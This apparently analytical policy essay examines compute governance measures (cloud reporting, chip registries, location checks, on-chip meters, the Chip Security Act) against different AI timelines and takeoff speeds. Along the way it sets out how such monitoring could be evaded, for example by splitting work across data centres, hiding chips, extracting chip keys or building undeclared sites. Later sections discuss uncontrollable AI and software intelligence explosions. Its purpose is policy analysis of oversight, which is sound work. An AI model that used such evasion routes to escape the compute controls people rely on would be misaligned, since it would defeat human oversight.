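With more time, governments could also develop institutions and technical controls that they can't develop by 2028. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force after twenty-five. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters, which would count the operations a chip performs, need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started now, the meters would be in place between 2032 and 2034, which is too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right but more than fifteen years before an AI system that arrives in 2050. By 2050, owners would have replaced the whole stock of chips several times.

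Replacing old chips with metered ones may not take all the old chips out of use. Decoupled DiLoCo can combine different generations of chips in one training run, and in a test with two generations of Google's chips, the slower ones did not make the model worse. An old chip without a meter would lose much of its commercial value, but a covert group might still want it.

*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes more ambitious institutions. Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 study with Sastry, thought that fewer than 100 organizations worldwide were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. At the extreme, he imagined a compute bank, a set of data centers that an international agency would run and grant access to, modeled on the banks that store nuclear fuel. The shift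 to cloud computing makes this easier, because most users already rent chips they don't physically hold, and the owner can cut off their access at any time.

How much such institutions would achieve depends on why dangerous AI took so long. Suppose it took until 2050 because every kind of progress slowed, so that in the illustrative model the compute requirement only halves each year, the largest training runs grow 1.5-fold and chips improve 1.2-fold. A 16-chip cluster could then reach a capability only 14 years after it first became possible in year 24, compared with about four years for a 10^28 capability at today's growth rates. Even a control that took ten years to build could be used for 28 years before then. This is the best case for compute controls in the range of forecasts, provided that governments keep enforcing the cap throughout.

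If AI instead took until 2050 because researchers lacked one idea, as in Byrnes's scenario of an algorithm that needs only a gaming card, 24 years of inspections would have produced a good register of chips that weren't needed to build it. Governments can't tell these two cases apart in advance. If they wait to find out, the meters may come too late, because Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated only about as long as the meters take to develop and install.

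Heim regards compute governance as temporary in either case. He expects it to give governments years, perhaps decades, to prepare for a world where many people can train powerful systems. After that, he would rely on those who still have the most compute, such as governments and large companies, whose better models could detect and block attacks by weaker ones. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pictured this as a permanent standoff between AI systems, too fast for people to follow. Heim thought the defense might be more manual, but he had no firm answer.

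## Which compute measures could work within a few years

A government would need only months to make cloud companies report their largest customers. Requiring chips that count their own operations and resist tampering would take longer, because nobody has built such a chip yet. The lead times below don't include the political debate beforehand.

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware measures on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" measures exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a harder test: whether a state could satisfy itself that a rival with every reason to cheat was keeping an agreement on large-scale AI. They think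 whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could give some assurance at short notice. A rival could probably still evade security features in chips, network taps and physical sensors until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud companies | Currently deployable | Months |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Months to a year |
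| Chip registry | Near-term | One to two years |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Months |
| Data center inspections | Currently deployable | About a year |
| Monitors attached to chips | Requires R&D | Three years or more |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | One to two years |
| Meters and licenses inside chips | Requires R&D | 5.5 to 8 years |

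The last row adds up the development and rollout times that Ansari cites. The other lead times are rough guesses.

### Reports and customer checks

Cloud companies already record most of what a regulator would want to know. They log which chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw, because they need this information to bill customers and plan capacity. A reporting requirement would add only a deadline and an official who can interpret the figures. It would reveal large training runs on rented chips, but not runs on a developer's own chips unless it also covered companies that own their chips.

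Software can also guess from these records what a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

President Biden's revoked executive order included versions of both measures. Cloud companies had to report clusters that had fast enough internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. They also had to verify the identity of foreign customers.

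The American rule now in force works through chip sales. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license from anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Without the rule, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent one in Malaysia.

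The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. In six months, that many could perform nearly 5×10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

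The rule took effect four days after the bureau announced it. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Lead times can hardly be shorter, because nobody had to build anything. The rule also gives officials no technical means of detecting lies. A seller needs the license only if it knows about the prohibited use, and a customer can hide its real owner.

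Customers can also split their work across data centers. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. Twenty unrelated data centers that each rented out 700 H100s would each stay below it, but together they could perform almost 9×10^25 FLOP in six months. It is unclear whether the bureau would consider them linked once a customer trained one model across them. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the answer may change.

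Ansari describes a possible remedy in which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. They wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data, but they would have to pool their totals.

### Registries, satellites and inspectors

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the factory to the scrapyard. It can reveal that chips have gone missing, which a cloud company's reports can't. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation, so officials could register new chips at the factory. They would also need identifiers that are hard to copy, a rule requiring owners to report resales, and people to check the entries.

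Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Some of the chips already sold are in places where no official can check them. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

Inspectors can check a chip registry without seeing every chip. If a share p of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see k registered chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1% missing, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance, whether the registry lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. With 0.1% missing, inspectors need a sample of 3,000 for the same chance. Even 0.1% of a ten-million-chip registry is 10,000 chips, which could perform 6×10^25 FLOP in six months.

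Satellites and electricity meters can help find large undeclared data centers. At 700 watts each, 16,000 H100s draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, and nearly all of that power becomes heat, which infrared cameras may detect. Sixteen H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a city.

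The equipment for monitoring a data center's power use already exists, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often the method raises false alarms. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, because a state could put a data center underground or under water. However, the state would then have to hire builders with unusual skills, who might reveal the project.

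Inspections need legal access and trained staff but no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and look for hidden rooms, but they can't see what a rack is computing. A government could probably start visiting the largest data centers on its own territory within a year. Rival states would need an agreement before inspecting each other's data centers. They could protect secrets the way nuclear inspections do, by having representatives of the host country accompany the inspectors throughout.

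Staff could also report violations, and relying on them takes little preparation. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. A government with a secret project would pick loyal people and watch them, so the real chances are probably lower.

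Baker and colleagues note that automation could leave projects with fewer people who might talk. Whistleblower programs, unlike most compute measures, may therefore work better if dangerous AI comes soon than if it comes late.

### Monitors attached to the chips

Devices outside the chip could check what existing chips are doing, so a government wouldn't have to wait for owners to replace those chips. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds. Network taps record a random sample of the data that passes between chips, which inspectors compare with the work the operator declared. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw.

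Inspectors would also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, because sensors alone can't show that the work is real. Suppose an operator declares a training run that occupied 100,000 H100s for 90 days. The pieces match when the inspectors rerun them, but the whole run should have taken only 80 days. The operator then has to explain the other 10 days, about 11% of the chips' time.

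Sensor error limits how much hidden work this monitoring can detect. With an error of 5% on the same cluster, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, or 3×10^25 FLOP over six months. Baker and colleagues therefore expect such monitoring to suit the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of compute dangerous.

Manufacturers might have to produce millions of sensors, though one per rack would be enough if inspectors accepted a larger error. Engineers would also have to build the trusted computers and develop tests for forged training records. The taps that reveal the most require changes to proprietary network hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Funding has been small. One fund granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on a leading design, and another funder announced $2–10 million in 2025 for mechanisms in hardware. With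 much more money, simple sensors at the largest data centers might be ready in three years, but they would still have to withstand attacks by a determined state.

### Checking where a chip is

Software can check a chip's location sooner than attached monitors can check its work. The leading method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
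3. The server measures the time t for the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip must be within c·t/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light.

If a chip replies to a server within four milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometers of that server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up.

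*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could support such a system. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It recommends location checks backed by physical inspections, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks. The two views of cost are compatible, because following up suspicious signals requires staff as well as servers. CSET would also let companies try different methods before the government mandates one, which adds to the lead time.

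One weakness is that the server recognizes a key rather than the chip itself, so someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key and answer the server from somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

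Verifying a chip's location may not be enough. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and what for. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents through a front company would pass a location check.

### The Chip Security Act and the defense bill

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some protection against smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment,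 according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It sets these deadlines for the Commerce Department:

- Within one year of enactment, the department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count.
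- Within the same year, it must require reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years to require them, but it may decide not to.

If the act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanism.

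Rehman objects that owners can move chips before an audit they expect. This seems right, because sampling a registry works only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will ask to see. She also wants the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the March version allows but doesn't require. This seems right too, because a future treaty would benefit from good records of earlier sales.

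Congress has been negotiating the act as part of the annual defense bill, along with two other export control measures aimed at China, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports all three bills, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

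The chip measures' prospects improved on December 3, when Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed before lawmakers could attach the measures to the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. As of December 4, Congress was still expected to release the defense bill's final text, so the deadlines from March may have changed.

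### Mechanisms in new chips and how fast they spread

Mechanisms inside chips could reveal the most. A chip could sign a record of the model, code and data it has processed, count its operations, or slow down without a valid license. In one design Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. Another design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which can shut down part of it. Each block would use 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

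Protecting such a mechanism from the chip's owner is much harder. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari suggests a more modest standard for treaties, under which tampering only has to leave traces that inspectors can find.

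A finished design also has to spread. One argument against on-chip mechanisms is that new chips take several years to dominate the world's stock. To test this, suppose that installed compute doubles every d months, all new chips carry the mechanism from a certain date, and owners keep all their old chips. After m months, total compute is 2^(m/d) times what it was on that date. The uncovered part hasn't changed, so the covered share is

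1 − 2^(−m/d).

| Doubling time | Covered after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 24 months | 29% | 50% | 65% |

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the installed stock grows at the same rate, it doubles about every nine months, and new chips would provide more than half of the world's compute after that time. The four years of rollout that Ansari cites would bring coverage to about 97% of compute. So the argument is wrong about how long new chips take to dominate, at least while the industry grows this fast, but right about the whole lead time, because chipmakers have to develop the mechanism first.

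The remaining 3% can still matter a lot because the old chips all still exist. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One percent of those, or 15,000 to 20,000 chips, could perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in six months. These chips also become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

If all new chips carry the mechanism from 2029 instead of 2027, about six times as much compute will escape it at the current rate of growth. The formula also holds only if every new chip has the mechanism, but the Chip Security Act covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad. If 30% of new compute carried the mechanism, coverage after three years would be 28%. Old and exempt chips would still need a registry, inspections or attached monitors.

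### Timelines of one, three and six years

If dangerous AI is a year away, governments have to rely mostly on powers and staff they already have. They can demand reports from developers and cloud companies, enforce export and remote-access rules, protect whistleblowers, and use intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centers. Inspectors might have time for first visits to the largest sites. These measures could give a government a fair picture of the big clusters on its own territory, but would leave it much less sure about a rival's.

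With three years, governments could add a registry of new chips, surprise inspections, location checks and perhaps simple sensors at the largest data centers. If every new chip supported location checks from the end of the first year, the checks would cover 81–84% of the world's compute by the end of the third. Software updates could extend them to some older chips whose owners cooperate. Sensors at declared data centers won't help much if nobody looks for undeclared ones, because a careful cheat will use whichever is less likely to be caught. If a regime has a 90% chance of catching violations in declared data centers and a 30% chance of finding undeclared ones, its chance of catching that cheat is only about 30%.

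On-chip meters become realistic at six years, but only if work starts now. If compute doubles every ten months and the meters take 18 months to develop, they would cover 98% of compute by the end of the sixth year. If development takes four years, they would cover 81%, and a government that waited two years before starting would have no meters in use by then.

Several preparations would cost little even if dangerous AI were decades away. Governments can record chip sales, train inspectors, protect whistleblowers, and pay security researchers to build and attack prototypes. Sales records are especially worth starting early because it will be hard to reconstruct in 2040 who bought a chip in 2027. A $100 million research program would cost about 0.25% of Anthropic's current annual spending on compute.

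Some of this work would have uses besides preventing catastrophe. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

Compulsory on-chip licenses would be much harder to justify on long timelines. Whoever controlled the licenses could disable other countries' data centers, so importing countries would have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips instead. Governments that expect to have twenty years can develop and test on-chip licensing now and decide later whether to require it.

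## How takeoff speed changes the number of developers that rules must cover

The number of developers a rule has to cover depends on how long the leader takes to pass through the dangerous range of capability and on how far behind the others are. Suppose this range starts where a model can first help someone do serious damage and ends where AI far exceeds people at everything. If the leader takes T months to cross the range and another developer enters it L months after the leader, the two are in it together only if T is longer than L, and then for T − L months.

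Developers that arrive after the leader's AI has taken off matter less. By then, the leader's AI is probably either under control and strong enough to help contain weaker systems, or out of control, in which case rules for other developers come too late.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough idea of the lags. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on general benchmarks and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October, based on GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Training a new model on a small cluster is much harder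 than running one. In the illustrative model, a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today comes within reach of 16 H100s about four years after the leader could first build it.

The table shows how long each follower would share the dangerous range with the leader.

| Follower | Lag | Two-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general benchmarks | 3 months | None | 21 months | 9.8 years |
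| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | None | 17–18 months | 9.4–9.5 years |
| Model that runs on one gaming card | 6–12 months | None | 12–18 months | 9–9.5 years |
| Model trained on 16 H100s | 4 years | None | None | 6 years |

With a two-month takeoff, rules need to cover only the leader and any rival less than two months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models. With a two-year takeoff, the companies that release open-weight models reach the lower level within three to seven months. By the end of the first year, anyone with a gaming graphics card can run a model at that level, so rules for developers no longer cover everyone who could do damage. With a ten-year takeoff, small unmonitored clusters could also train such models during the last six years.

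This calculation treats the lag as fixed, which is reasonable if only the leader speeds up once it is in the range. If all developers speed up or slow down together, the lag changes in proportion to the length of the takeoff, and the number of developers in the range stays the same. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Suppose a follower trails the leader by that much and the dangerous range is 28 points wide, about what the frontier gains in two years. If both move at the same speed, the follower enters the range when the leader is 29% of the way through, however long the takeoff lasts. If the leader moves four times as fast as the follower, it leaves the range before the follower arrives. A takeoff that is slow because chips are scarce for everybody therefore need not bring more developers into the range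 than a fast one.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the open-weight lag range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI puts the 2026 average at four months, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. So some of the apparent catching up probably comes from tuning models to well-known tests. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about small models that fit on gaming cards.

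Mozilla also finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about eleven months, though the private benchmarks are a good reason not to rely on that projection.

The cybersecurity estimates also conflict. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed model of December 2025 overall and the best one of February 2026 on cyber tasks. By that measure, open models are closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, the opposite of what Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures suggest.

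Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind. But serious attacks are more like the simulation than the short tasks, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

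These disagreements matter most for takeoffs of about three to ten months. In a six-month takeoff with a three-month lag, rules have to cover Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, for the last three months. If the lag is nine months, they have to cover only the leading closed developers. For a takeoff of two months or two years, all of these estimates lead to much the same policy.

All of them also compare released models. 机器之心 reports that charts Anthropic published in December show three internal models, from August, September and November, that were still unreleased. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Followers may also have unreleased models, but their lag behind the models Anthropic can already use is probably longer than their lag behind the ones it sells.

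### The access effect and the performance effect

In a longer takeoff, more and more developers can afford to train a dangerous model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, gives a simple model of how this happens. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the money into f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, so

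p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the biggest spenders.

If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, the cost of the capability falls about ninefold a year. At that rate, if the leader spends $1 billion on a training run now, a follower that spends $10 million will reach the leader's present level in 2.1 years, whether or not the leader's budget grows. By then, the leader will be using a hundred times as much compute as the follower if its budget stays the same, and about 1,800 times as much if its budget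 quadruples every year, which is how fast Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing.

The leader's advantage lasts as long as better performance keeps making models more useful. Interconnects describes the 2025 market this way, with closed models opening up more valuable tasks while open ones stay in "perpetual catch-up". Leaders can extend their advantage by raising their budgets and keeping their methods secret. They lose it when performance on a task can't improve much further. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further investment in that skill gains the leader almost nothing and everyone else catches up. In direct competition, such as stock trading or a lawsuit, even a slight lead can still be worth a lot.

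The access effect hardly matters to governments if only the world's most capable model can do catastrophic harm, but it matters a great deal if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues call a dangerous ability that appears at such a level "Capability X". Large investors get it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. If X is the ability to design a pathogen, a person who has it can use it even if the leader has 1,800 times as much compute. The leader's advantage helps only if the leader can use its better models to protect people.

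The model assumes that developers can use only the AI systems they train themselves. Published weights remove that limit, which is why systems that run on a gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, while new systems trained on 16 chips lag it by around four years.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

A compute threshold can be absolute, such as 10^25 FLOP, or relative, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind would cover through 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate forecast through 2030.

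| Models above | By the end of 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103–306 | No comparable forecast |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 | 61–528 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14–16 a year | 3–56 a year |

In Epoch AI's middle scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and 11 are near that year's largest run in training compute. The scenario assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that the biggest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Like Kumar and Manning's forecast, Epoch AI's predates Anthropic's disclosure, so it may count too many models above absolute thresholds. But it also counts a model and all its later variants as one and leaves out models that aren't notable, so a law that counted every variant could cover many more.

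The figures are also for models rather than developers. If four companies each release three or four large models a year, a relative threshold covers about 15 models but only four companies. Epoch AI recommends forecasting the number of developers as a next step, and that number would be more useful to a regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire.

An absolute threshold can cover an old model and miss a much more capable new one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the European Union's threshold. The original version of GPT-4 scores 126 on the capability index. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took an estimated 4.2×10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, and scores 146.

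A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models fairly steady but can stop covering models with a known dangerous capability. Suppose a capability requires the largest training run in the world today, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest run at any time. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year while the compute needed for the capability falls sixfold, the ratio between them grows 24-fold a year. The compute needed for the capability falls below the threshold after ln 10 / ln 24 years, or about nine months.

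The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, and one exceptionally large run can raise a relative threshold enough to exempt everyone else. If Nesov's guess of 1.5×10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's postponed model is right, the threshold would rise to 1.5×10^26 FLOP and exempt most of the company's 2026 models.

In a two-month takeoff, the choice between absolute and relative thresholds makes little difference. Even if the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows only 26% in two months, so a sensible threshold of either kind that covers the leaders at the start will still cover them at the end. But both kinds could miss a takeoff driven by better software, because the leader could improve its AI without a larger training run.

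In a two-year takeoff, an absolute threshold would cover dozens or hundreds of mostly harmless models. A relative threshold would cover about 15 models a year, but for the last fifteen months a follower could reproduce the first dangerous capability without reporting anything. A regulator would do better to use a relative threshold for finding new dangers and a separate, lower threshold for capabilities that tests have already shown to be dangerous. The lower threshold would have to keep falling, which would burden small developers.

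Regulators can handle a larger number of models more easily if crossing the threshold has only mild consequences. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds as a first filter that triggers notification and then closer evaluation, and using test results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Officials can read 300 notifications a year, but they would struggle to carry out 300 full safety reviews.

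### Few developers and little time

If takeoff takes two months, governments have to deal with only a handful of companies they already know. Persuading or ordering four companies to follow a limit is much easier than reaching everyone who can download a model. The companies also have large, conspicuous data centers and enough money at stake to take a penalty seriously.

But governments have almost no time to respond. The American rule on remote access to chips gives existing data centers 90 days to get a license, a month longer than the whole takeoff. A company that reports once a quarter might send its next report after its AI has reached the upper level. Before takeoff began, officials would need legal authority, a way to test the models and a plan for stopping a run, because they couldn't pass a law or train inspectors during it.

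Rules that apply when a company releases a model would also come too late. Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in December, so a two-month takeoff could easily begin and end inside a company before the public saw anything. Rules would have to cover the leading developers while they develop and use models internally.

The leading developers could also adopt limits voluntarily, such as the common limits that Pachocki proposes. Kaplan is eager to work on such measures and writes that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Companies can adopt a limit faster than a legislature can, but they can also drop it when a competitor gets ahead, and outsiders who can't test internal models may not find out in time.

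Slowing the leader can also increase the number of developers that rules must cover. Suppose the American government makes the leader stop at the lower level for six months. On Raschka's figures, Moonshot reaches that level after three months, and the American government can't simply order a Chinese company to stop. If the pause lasts a year, gaming cards can run models at that level too. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. A rule that binds four companies therefore gains time roughly equal to the nearest outsider's lag, unless a treaty or export controls also hold the outsiders back.

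### Many developers and time to adapt

A slow takeoff gives people evidence of danger before the most powerful systems exist. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Governments that have seen real damage will find it easier to pass strict laws, but those laws will have to cover more developers, including some in countries that don't cooperate.

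This favors using the delay to build defenses. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the critical period. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, calls a similar interval an adaptation buffer in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that preparing during this interval is more realistic than trying to prevent a capability's spread indefinitely, which requires increasingly intrusive controls as costs fall. Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), group preparations by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, a company can patch its software, and a hospital can keep backups to recover from an attack.

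The length of the buffer depends on the lag, so a slow takeoff doesn't automatically make it longer, but it does spread the dangers out. Suppose ten dangerous capabilities appear at even intervals between the lower and upper levels, and each spreads widely six months after it first appears. In a ten-year takeoff, one appears each year, and defenders can spend each buffer on a single problem. In a two-year takeoff, they have to work on two or three at a time. In a two-month takeoff, all ten appear before the first buffer is half over.

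Cybersecurity is the best current test of whether such a buffer is long enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had taken Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Finding and fixing a flaw within six months is therefore not enough if an attacker can use the fix to build an attack before users install it. Defenders also can't rely on open models to refuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

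If open models trail by six or seven months, restricting access to the best closed models gives defenders about half a year with tools that most attackers lack. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. That is probably right about any particular ability in the long run, but "moot" is an overstatement because defenders still benefit from the delay.

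Defenders can do more with half a year in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a company with a better model can find and fix flaws before weaker models exploit them. Even if performance stops improving, large investors can run many more copies of a model than an attacker can. Defense is harder in biology, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to act early on capabilities that favor attackers and to restrict other things attackers need, such as laboratory equipment.

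Adaptation is weakest against AI that nobody can control because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, defenders may not be able to use a more advanced model if it is itself uncontrollable. Even if every leading company recognizes the danger and holds back, falling costs let more developers build such a system, and a single careless one could do so. If this is the main danger, a ten-year takeoff could be harder to govern than a two-year one, because small unmonitored clusters would be able to train dangerous models for most of the ten years.

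## Software intelligence explosions inside existing clusters

A two-month takeoff has to happen almost entirely on chips that companies have already installed, because nobody can build a chip factory in that time and even a finished chip design takes months to manufacture. The fastest forecasts therefore depend on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Export controls and factory inspections don't slow this process once it starts, because it needs no new chips.

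Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen inside existing clusters depends mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and on how far extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute. Nobody has measured either well.

### The feedback loop

A company whose AI can do research runs many copies of it on inference compute. The copies propose changes to a model's design, data or training method, write the code, and test the changes with experiment compute. Better software lets the company run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those copies look for the next improvements.

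AI could also speed up its own development through hardware. It could design better chips, but factories would have to make them and owners install them. It could help build more factories, perhaps with robots, which would take even longer. These hardware loops might eventually produce more progress than the software loop, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a fixed set of chips. But they depend on factories and shipments that governments can watch, while the software loop can run inside one company's data centers.

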